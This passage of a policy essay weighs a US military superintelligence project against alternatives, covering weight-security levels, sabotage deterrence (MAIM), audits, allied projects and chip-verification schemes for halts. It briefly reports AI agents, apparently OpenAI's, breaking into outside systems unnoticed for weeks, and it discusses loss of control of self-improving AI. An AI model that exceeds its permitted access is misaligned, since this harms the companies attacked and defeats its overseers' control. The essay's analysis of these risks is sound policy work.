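| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and disloyal insiders | Most frontier developers are moving towards it |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | At least 1.5 to 2 years of work and a "massive investment" |
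| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies | Almost certainly new data centres, designed for security from the start |

The estimates of developers' current security levels come from *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker thought a few developers might have started work on SL4. An AI security expert gave Harris and Harris the figures for SL4 and SL5 in early 2025.

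At SL5, a developer keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, routinely inspects devices, and adds noise to mask the signals that leak from its equipment. A former officer of the Israeli intelligence service Mossad told Harris and Harris that even people who understand cybersecurity underestimate how hard this would be. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first detailed standard for data centres at this level, appeared only in 2026. It assumes that attackers' expertise is "years ahead of the public state of the art".

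State agencies can also try more than once. RAND rated each method by the chance that a single operation would succeed. If that chance is 10 percent and the attempts are independent, an agency that tries twelve times has a 72 percent chance of succeeding at least once. RAND thinks its ratings may be too low, because most advanced operations stay hidden for years.

A military project would have one large security advantage over a commercial one. RAND assumes that a commercial developer has to keep its models online for customers, which makes them hard to isolate. A project with no customers could store its weights in far fewer places and give far fewer people access to them.

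### What Gladstone AI found

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI and national security. They spent a year investigating what a national superintelligence project would need and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and data centre builders. They and a group of former special forces soldiers also toured a large AI data centre.

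The soldiers quickly found ways to disable the site. According to the site's head of security, one attack would have cost less than $30,000 and disabled a $2 billion facility for at least six months. Nobody had thought of the simple additions to the building that would have blocked the cheapest versions of the attack.

Supply chains would take much longer to fix. American data centres depend on Chinese factories for electrical equipment, such as parts for transformers, and a manufacturer could hide a means of spying or sabotage in it. China could also delay deliveries. One Taiwanese company makes about 70 percent of the small chips that monitor and manage servers. Taiwan also has nearly all the capacity for packaging, the step that joins an AI processor to its memory. Harris and Harris expected the first large American packaging plant in 2028, with about a tenth of the capacity its Taiwanese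 partner planned for that year.

They were most worried about staff. A senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at frontier developers were born abroad, and that many are Chinese nationals. Intelligence officers they interviewed said Beijing pressures such people by punishing their relatives in China, starting with small measures such as worse healthcare and ending with prison. It sometimes does the same to American citizens of Chinese origin.

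Harris and Harris conclude that every American frontier developer is "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has sources inside. Outsiders can't check this, because most of the witnesses are anonymous and many passages in the published report are blacked out. Some of the witnesses work in security and might exaggerate the need for it. And if China could take any model it wanted, its companies would probably not have been months behind in 2026, unless the government was keeping the stolen models to itself. It seems more likely that China gets useful ideas fairly often and complete weights rarely or never. But China's spies may not have made AI their top priority yet, and a project to build superintelligence would change that.

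### What the state can add, and what it costs

Intelligence agencies know of attack methods that companies don't. Harris and Harris found that developers received no regular warnings about them, and a former military security specialist told them he would not trust AI chips against a hostile state "unless the NSA or CIA is involved in designing them". A government can also guard sites, vet staff continuously and run counter-intelligence operations.

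But these measures slow research. Vetting for a weapons project covers relatives and foreign travel, and staff may have to hand over their personal phones for inspection. Harris and Harris admit that this frustrates researchers and that a project would lose some of the most capable ones. They also report that the current Top Secret clearance process is too slow and misses easily available information, such as a criminal record in another county.

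A rough calculation shows how much delay is worth accepting to prevent theft. Suppose AGI is 24 months away at the current pace, the United States leads China by eight months, and there is a 60 percent chance that China steals the decisive model and wipes out the lead. The expected lead is then 3.2 months. If state protection cuts the chance of theft to 20 percent, it increases the expected lead only if it slows research by less than about 14 percent. If it slows research by 25 percent, the lead disappears even without a theft.

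American agencies have also failed to keep their own secrets. RAND lists US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. WikiLeaks published a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools in 2017. In 2015, the government revealed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people. A spy could use those records to find staff with debts or relatives in China. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the atomic bomb's design to the Soviet Union despite the site's soldiers, fences and censors.

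The agencies are probably still better at security than the companies, most of which had not reached SL3. But companies could get much of the benefit without a government project. Harris and Harris want the government to share intelligence with developers, help vet their staff and pay for secure data centres whether or not it starts a project. Most of the officials and specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run such a project well day to day. Aschenbrenner therefore goes too far in claiming that security alone makes a project necessary, although no company can provide all the security needed by itself.

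### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A rival that can't steal the AI might try to stop the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this to become normal, and call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower dares to attack because the other would destroy it in return.

The argument begins with a state that sees its rival making a bid for dominance through AI. The state expects to be in danger whether the rival keeps control of the AI or loses it, so it threatens to disable the project. If the rival carries on, the state climbs a ladder of increasingly serious attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example:

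1. Spies read the developer's messages and break into its employees' devices.
2. Saboteurs secretly damage training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or their power supply, or delete code.
4. The armed forces strike data centres or power plants.
5. The conflict spreads to many data centres at once, or to targets unrelated to AI.

Secret sabotage would be hard to recognise because training runs often go wrong without it. The only visible sign might be a model that turns out worse than its developers had hoped. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, also caused damage that looked like ordinary faults, and it reached machines that had no internet connection.

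Hendrycks and colleagues argue that neither side will try to build superintelligence alone if each knows the other could sabotage or attack its project. They think this standoff could delay superintelligence and prevent many cases of loss of control. They don't expect it to last for decades, but hope it would give rivals time and a reason to accept inspections.

A government might try to protect its data centres by building them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the chips would be difficult, and adding more later would be harder still. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction or threaten a different target. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree not to protect their data centres in this way, as the United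 States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. They also recommend putting data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

They disagree on this with Harris and Harris, who want a US project to be as hard to damage as possible. Protecting against theft also affects a rival differently from protecting against sabotage. If the United States prevents theft of its model weights, China loses a chance to catch up but can still stop the project. If the United States also makes its data centres safe from attack, China has to act before they are finished or accept whatever the project produces.

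### Why the authors of MAIM oppose a Manhattan Project

Hendrycks and colleagues map the possible outcomes of an American superintelligence project. China may sabotage it, which leads to escalation. If China doesn't, either country may pull ahead. The leader may then lose control of self-improving AI systems, in which case everyone dies. If the leader keeps control, it may obtain a weapon that overcomes the other side. Without one, the two countries remain hostile nuclear powers, with little change in the balance between them.

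The project's supporters get what they want only if China leaves the project alone, the United States pulls ahead, its AI stays under control, and the AI produces a decisive weapon. If each step has a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 24 percent.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't estimate any of these probabilities, so the tree doesn't establish their conclusion that extreme escalation is the typical result. It also leaves out a more modest success, in which the project improves US defences and China tolerates this. But it shows that faster research, the benefit supporters usually stress, helps with only one of the four steps and could make the others less likely.

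### Would the threat work?

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, describes MAIM as a forecast that countries will use force to stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend ways to manage this situation, and critics have challenged both the forecast and the recommendations.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither country can see the other's progress well enough. Satellites can find data centres but not better algorithms. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because DeepSeek had used far less computing power than they expected. A state might miss a breakthrough, or it might attack because it mistook a new cloud computing service for a bid for dominance. Spying to measure a rival's progress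 also looks much like spying to steal its technology, so checking can increase tension.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that a rival is about to make its bid, and that spies detect 90 percent of real bids but also raise the alarm in 10 percent of harmless years. About two thirds of alarms would then be false. Real spies may do worse, since OpenAI took 54 days to understand what its own agents were doing in 2026.

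*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections it proposes would reduce the problem. This is fair, but most of these inspections do not yet exist, while states can prepare sabotage immediately. A government that adopted MAIM's threat of sabotage without the inspections would be more likely to act on a false alarm.

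Critics also object that nobody knows which activity would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a limit on fully autonomous AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human help. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, argues that such research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months or years, and that threats can work without exact limits. The United States, for example, has never said precisely how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

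That comparison supports their argument less than they suggest, because a country knows whether it has shut down another's power grid, while the automation of research is gradual. By February 2025, employees at frontier developers were telling Harris and Harris that AI wrote as much as half of their company's code. A developer could move from heavy use of AI to fully automated research without any visible event, and its own managers might disagree about when it happened.

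Dispersed computing also makes an attack harder. Arnold counts at least a dozen frontier developers in the United States, some with several sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier training still needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in buildings too large and hot to hide. They are right about today's models, but disabling enough of these buildings is harder than finding one. If China had an 80 percent chance of disabling any one site, its chance of disabling five independent sites would be only 33 percent. A merged project at a single site would lose this protection. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) therefore want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that a rival has less to gain by attacking it.

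Perhaps the hardest question is whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it, so it may as well try. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state, the attempt costs 10, and *m* is the probability that a rival disables the project. The expected gain is

100(1 − *m*) − 10,

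which stays positive until *m* reaches 90 percent. If sabotage brought a further loss of 100, for example through a wider war, the attempt would stop being worthwhile at 45 percent. The threat therefore deters much better when it includes more than the loss of the project, but that also makes it more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a state would race at all costs if it expected such a strong response. Even if one did, they argue, it would have to spend money on protection, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. These effects would be a much smaller benefit than the stable standoff in the original paper.

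### Would either side really attack?

The main danger of an attack is that the victim will strike back. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, doubt that retaliation for sabotage would be reliable, partly because a victim might not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja say the reliability of retaliation doesn't matter, because MAIM works by disabling a project before it succeeds rather than by punishing an attacker afterwards. But the attacker still has to consider how the victim will respond. If a state responds to the sabotage of a training run by attacking the other side's power grid, the conflict has escalated beyond the limits that were supposed to contain it.

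Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. States do launch preventive attacks. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons at the time. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before its first test, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, but it didn't go ahead. China now has hundreds of warheads, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that either country would start a war over seemingly harmless research, unless an intelligence explosion was plainly under way.

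Secret sabotage is much more likely than a missile attack. It costs little, the attacker can deny it, and the US and China already break into each other's networks. Some former NSA officers told Harris and Harris that if an American company gets close to superintelligence on the current path, they expect China to copy its model, quietly damage its training runs and let Chinese developers finish the work. This is a guess by people whose job is to imagine such attacks, but none of these steps requires a war.

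### Does a military label make an attack more likely?

Harris and Harris say that sabotage is "just as likely" if private companies develop frontier AI, because a rival responds to what the AI can do, regardless of who owns it. A Chinese general who feared that an American superintelligence could find his submarines would still fear it if Google owned it. Several frontier developers already supply the Pentagon with models for classified work, so Beijing may see little difference between a private project and a military one.

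Capability isn't all that a rival considers, though. It also has to guess what the owner intends. A company that sells subscriptions has an obvious commercial reason to build better models, but a secret military laboratory doesn't. Let *b* be the rival's estimate of the probability that the project is a bid for dominance, *H* the harm it expects from a successful bid, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent it, and *R* the expected cost of retaliation. An attack is worthwhile if

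*bsH* > *R*.

If a military label raises *b* from 0.2 to 0.6, the rival will accept three times as much retaliation. The label could also raise *R*, because Washington would find it harder to overlook an attack on a military base than a mysterious failure at a company. The label makes an attack more likely only if *b* rises by a larger proportion than *R*. For secret sabotage, *R* probably changes little because the attacker hopes not to be identified, so the label is more likely to attract sabotage than bombing.

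Official language could raise *b* even if no project exists. A worried Chinese analyst might mistake the Pentagon's renamed Super Intelligence Office, or the Genesis Mission, for an attempt to build superintelligence.

The risk of attack would depend more on what the project does than on what it is called. Harris and Harris argue that the project could protect itself only by attacking as well as defending, and they want it to disrupt Chinese AI projects from the start. American companies don't sabotage their Chinese competitors, so a military project run this way would give China a reason to retaliate that an equally capable private developer would not. This undercuts the claim that sabotage is equally likely in both cases.

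The project would also have to train its models in today's vulnerable facilities until an SL5 data centre was ready, and building one takes well over a year. A rival could watch the construction from space. China would know that its chance to steal or sabotage the AI was running out, and it could work out how much time was left from announced plans rather than guesses.

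## What could be done instead?

The usual comparison between a US military project and a hostile state's leaves out a government's other options. Some would change who owns the most capable AI, and others would change how fast anyone builds it. Each still has to address the worry behind the military project, that China might carry on regardless.

### Private developers under outside audit

The Trump administration's policy is to leave AI with the companies and have them arrange their own checks. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

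Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks. A company's technical staff monitor each model in training and in use, particularly for hacking and for help with biological or chemical weapons, and try to make sure it doesn't break into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor each test whether those controls work. An independent committee of the company's board hears from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

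Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to have its internal team and auditor in place by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by that date.

An internal team of this kind might have helped OpenAI to act on the warnings it missed before the Hugging Face attack. The main weakness is that each company can choose its own auditor. Business Standard points out that the government neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies one method of testing. Accountancy had the same problem. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company, and after Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress set up a board to inspect auditors.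 No such board inspects AI auditors, and no court can enforce the accord, which Trump described as "morally binding".

The accord does nothing about China. American companies keep developing AI at the same speed, so Beijing gains no time to catch up and has no new reason to feel threatened. But the race also continues at a pace that is very dangerous according to Gan's model.

Congress could give the audits legal force. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such a law might develop. At first, developers would have to notify regulators before any training run above a set amount of computing power, usually 10²⁶ operations, about five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Later, they would also need approval before training, based on a written case that the run was safe, and again before release. If a company refused to comply, the government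 could stop it from accumulating enough advanced chips to train a frontier model. The law would not affect most of the industry, because only a few companies can carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year. But the paper builds on reporting rules in a Biden executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025.

### A civilian programme like Apollo

Chessen and Martell want a large national programme modelled on the Apollo Moon programme rather than the Manhattan Project. The army ran the Manhattan Project in secret to build one weapon, while a civilian agency ran Apollo in public and drew in schools, universities and companies. Each cost about 0.4 percent of American economic output a year, a share that would be roughly $100 billion a year today.

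Much of the money would go to spreading AI through the economy, including uses in education and health care, and local offices to help small businesses adopt AI, like the offices that already advise American farmers. The programme would also fund safety research, shared data, new power stations and alternatives to the transformer, which private developers have concentrated on. Chessen and Martell expect a secret military programme to make the public distrust AI. They cite nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public support partly because people associated it with the bomb.

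They also doubt that the United States would win a race to build the most data centres and power stations, because China is very good at such projects. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035, and it adds five times as much electricity generation each year as America does. They would rather the United States compete over who uses AI best, and present AGI as a peaceful scientific project so that Beijing has less reason to militarise its own.

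Apollo's history only partly supports this. NASA was a civilian agency, but that didn't prevent a race. President Kennedy started the Moon programme to beat the Soviet Union, which secretly ran its own programme to land a cosmonaut there. NASA did show that a civilian agency can stop during a race. After a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967, it flew no crews for more than 20 months while engineers redesigned the spacecraft. However, the engineers could examine the burnt capsule to find out what had gone wrong, and that kind of investigation might not be possible after losing control of an AI.

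The programme's limited size is a bigger problem. At $100 billion a year, it would spend about a seventh of what four technology companies planned to invest in 2026. It could do a lot for safety research and small businesses, but the companies would still build AGI at whatever speed they chose.

### Public ownership outside the security services

In autumn 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for taking AI into public ownership but keeping it away from the security services. A public owner would not have to beat competitors to market. If Congress also kept that owner separate from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, the people who command the armed forces would not also control the most capable AI. Davidson and colleagues fear that combination most.

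The United States has tried something similar with nuclear technology. In 1946 Congress voted to transfer the atomic programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the reactors and factories. The military still got its weapons, and the arsenal grew from about fifty bombs in 1948 to more than 30,000 warheads in the mid-1960s. A publicly owned AI developer would face the same military demands from a president who could probably appoint its board.

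Buying the developers would also be very expensive. Belfield considers nationalisation "very unlikely". The government would have to pay trillions of dollars at market prices, or seize the companies and fight them in court. Technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and much of that value depends on AI, so a takeover could cause a stock market crash. The Defense Production Act isn't designed to transfer ownership, and the government has little recent experience of running large industries. The price has risen since Belfield wrote. Anthropic alone, with a stock market valuation of almost $2 trillion, would cost nearly ten times what the Senate committee proposed for a year of military research and development.

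These objections apply equally to a military project that takes over the developers. Aschenbrenner avoids them by predicting that the companies will merge more or less voluntarily. A civilian government could instead found a new public developer, which would avoid paying for the existing companies. But the new developer would start behind the companies it was meant to replace, and they would keep racing one another and China.

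### A partnership with allies

Belfield favours a joint project between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. Lockheed Martin leads that programme, and allied governments share the cost and receive contracts and access to the aircraft according to how much they contribute. Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for running late and over budget.

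As a pilot, the partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build one large data centre and train a single frontier model with strict safety tests. If that worked, they would scale up and gradually absorb the remaining private and national projects. Chip makers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership, which would leave AI companies little choice about joining. The final arrangement could therefore look much like the merger that Aschenbrenner predicts.

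Allies have a lot to offer. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, makes machines that chip factories depend on. Canada, France and the Nordic countries have plenty of electricity. Allies could also threaten to start their own project if Washington shut them out, although those in East Asia depend on American protection and might not dare to.

Belfield ranks three kinds of project on seven qualities:

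| Quality | Private companies | US national project | US-led allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Security against theft | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Safety | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Avoiding a race | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Peace | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Resistance to misuse | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Feasibility | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

These rankings are one researcher's judgments, and he says the field has reached no consensus. He ranks a national project last on three of the seven qualities, though he thinks it would be the most secure. Adding up the ranks gives the national project and the private companies 16 each and the allied project 10, where lower is better. This sum gives feasibility the same weight as every other quality, which makes the allied project look better than it should.

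Belfield argues that China would fear an allied project less because the American president could hardly persuade several governments and companies in secret to join a surprise attack. The partners would also have to tell one another when a training run would start and how much computing power it would use, and they could pass some of this information on to Beijing.

This reassurance depends on the allies being able to block decisions. Yet Belfield expects the United States to make the main decisions and host the data centres, which American security agencies would protect. Allies could complain or leave, but Washington would keep any model that was already finished. Britain and Canada helped with the Manhattan Project, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. A real veto, enforced for example by chips that start a training run only when every partner has approved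 it, would reassure Beijing more but make the project much less attractive to an American president.

### Slowing down by agreement

In 2026, employees of AI companies called in a letter for an agreed slowdown in frontier AI development, as did Dario Amodei in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

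A company that slows down needs to know whether its competitors have slowed too. Besides running safety tests, the evaluators inside each company could tell it quickly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger is moderate, detecting cheating sooner makes restraint easier to sustain. The companies would probably also need help from the government, since American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

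The obvious difficulty with slowing down is that China could catch up. Suppose AGI is 24 months away for the United States and 32 for China. If the United States slows its progress by 25 percent, it takes 32 months and loses its whole lead. But if China relies on American models so much that every 10 percent cut in American speed slows China by 5 percent, the United States can slow by 40 percent before it loses its lead, with both countries finishing in 40 months. So officials who blame distillation for China's progress have a reason to think that pacing would reduce the American lead by less than it seems to.

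The administration disagrees. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times. An agreement among American companies also can't outlast the lead that makes it possible, unless Chinese companies join.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

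Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington summit set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

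The US and China also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which reported no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz adds that nobody has said what kind of incident would justify using the AI channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

Such a channel could still prevent a disaster. If agents like OpenAI's broke into a Chinese company, Washington could explain that it hadn't ordered the attack. But somebody would first have to realise what had happened, and OpenAI was slow to do so. The other side would also have to answer, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

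The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. Six days later the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to American chips, and Beijing objected.

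Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) describes a plan to build "strategic stability" between the countries. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) comes closest to Bessent's account. It reports that Xi wanted both countries to ensure AI "always remains under human control", a general remark that does not mention the armed forces.

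Bessent's wording also varied. He once said humans should be involved in any military decision, but another time spoke only of "major" operations. The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine, in which AI starts an action and humans monitor it, might satisfy the weaker version. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. In November 2024 the White House published a narrower commitment, a statement that then-President Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

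The talks have at least become regular. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December. But by the end of the Shenzhen meeting, they had announced nothing that would limit AI training or let either country inspect the other's data centres.

### What inspectors could see

Any agreement to limit AI would probably rely on counting and monitoring chips, because frontier training takes so many of them. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of equipment covered by international nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A register could therefore record every new chip at the factory and each later change of owner.

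Inspectors could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so moving a chip 8,000 kilometres further from the inspectors' computer would add at least 80 milliseconds to the round trip. Belfield puts the delay for a chip moved from Europe to China at a few microseconds, which is far too low. This error makes his proposal look weaker than it is, because a longer delay is easier to detect.

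A similar test can show whether a chip is in use, because a chip busy with other work won't finish a demanding calculation in time. If an operator secretly used a tenth of the chips it had declared idle, thirty tests on randomly chosen chips would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one. The inspectors would not learn what the chip was doing, which protects trade secrets but also limits the test. Commercial data centres keep most of their chips busy, and the test can't distinguish a chip serving customers from one training a forbidden model.

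A ban on training runs is easier to verify if it covers only very large ones. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations that lasts 100 days needs about 29,000 chips. These would use roughly 40 megawatts of electricity, no more than some large factories. Belfield expects runs 2,000 times larger to be possible by 2030, with data centres that need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. No government could hide a data centre of that size from satellites.

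But researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If the amount needed falls by two thirds each year, a model that takes 29,000 chips to train would take about 1,100 after three years and 360 after four. The last figure is below the roughly 750 chips that the November export rule lets a Chinese company use in a foreign data centre without a licence. A limit on computing power would therefore have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

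| What inspectors want to know | How they could check | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | A register, random inspections and timed replies | Chips sold before the register began, or made in secret |
| Whether a very large training run is under way | Satellite images, electricity use and questions to random chips | A smaller run, or one spread over many sites |
| What busy chips are doing | Access to the operator's records and staff | Training disguised as ordinary work for customers |
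| Whether researchers have found better algorithms | Interviews and whistleblowers | Most discoveries, since an idea needs no building |
| Whether a state is using a stolen model | Spying | A copy that runs on a modest number of chips |

Belfield accepts that his proposals make much less sense if algorithms improve quickly or developers learn to train one model across distant sites. Some of the hardware he wants, such as chips that stop working without regular permission from outside, needs years of development. Inspections of existing data centres and a register of new chips could begin much sooner.

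### A verified halt to superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute and others want governments to ban superintelligence, at least for now. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, asked Congress to do so and to pause advanced AI development. VOA reports that she was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it "hard to imagine" that humans could control a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

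An international halt would need a limit on training, an agency to inspect data centres and a way to punish violators. Belfield's design for an international AI agency could support a halt, though he doesn't propose one. Countries would get advanced chips only if they submitted to inspection, much as countries that give up nuclear weapons get access to civilian nuclear technology.

The bargain would be roughly even for Washington and Beijing. The United States would give up its lead, since China could still catch up to the permitted level, and China would give up its chance to overtake. Judging by the race models, each country's decision would depend largely on how much worse it considers a disaster than its rival's victory. The Baruch Plan failed partly because each side wanted the other to move first. A chip agreement could instead go in stages, with each shipment of chips to China following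 a successful inspection.

This offer loses value as Chinese chips improve. American chips are valuable to Beijing because Huawei's are still much weaker, but export controls may encourage China to build its own faster. A government that wanted a halt would therefore do better to offer access to chips soon, while China still needs it.

The main weakness of a halt is that a country could secretly break it, as the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty. AI research on a few thousand chips might be easier to hide than factories full of anthrax. The chips would also still exist, so a state that abandoned the agreement could restart training within days unless the others could lock its chips remotely or credibly threaten to sabotage its data centres. A halt would therefore work best against the enormous training runs that developers expect to need, and would be least effective if superintelligence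 needed little computing power.

It also has little political support in Washington. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and Congress hasn't passed even the domestic rules that an international agency would rely on.

### How the options compare

Most of these options can be combined. Outside auditors and an incident channel would help whether private companies, a public owner or an army builds the AI. A register of chips would help enforce export controls now and a treaty later. The hardest choice is between racing and slowing down, because a crash programme makes China less likely to believe an American offer to slow down.

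The table compares the options with the private race as it stood in late 2026. The entries are judgments, and several depend on whether the people in charge would use a lead to work on safety.

| Option | Speed towards AGI | Disaster risk | Abuse of power | China's likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military project | Slower during the merger, perhaps faster later | Higher if it races, lower if it is willing to stop | Greatest danger, because one chain of command holds the AI and the army | Theft, sabotage and perhaps a crash programme of its own |
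| Private developers under audit | Almost unchanged | Slightly lower | Company leaders keep their power, but competitors limit it | Carries on as before |
| Apollo-style civilian programme | Little change, though AI spreads faster | Slightly lower, through safety research | Lower if many people can use AI | Competes to put AI to use |
| Public ownership outside the security services | Slower at first | Lower if the owner doesn't race | Lower only if Congress can keep the president and the Pentagon out | Doubts that the separation is real |
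| US-led allied partnership | Slow to start, then perhaps faster | Lower if it uses its lead for safety | Lower if allies have a veto | Less fear of a surprise attack, more fear of exclusion from chips |
| Slowing by agreement among US companies | Slower | Lower until China draws level | Little change | Tries to catch up, with weaker American models to copy |
| Verified international halt | Stops above the agreed limit | Lowest while it holds | Lower, though inspectors gain considerable power | Joins if the terms and checks seem fair, and may cheat with small hidden projects |
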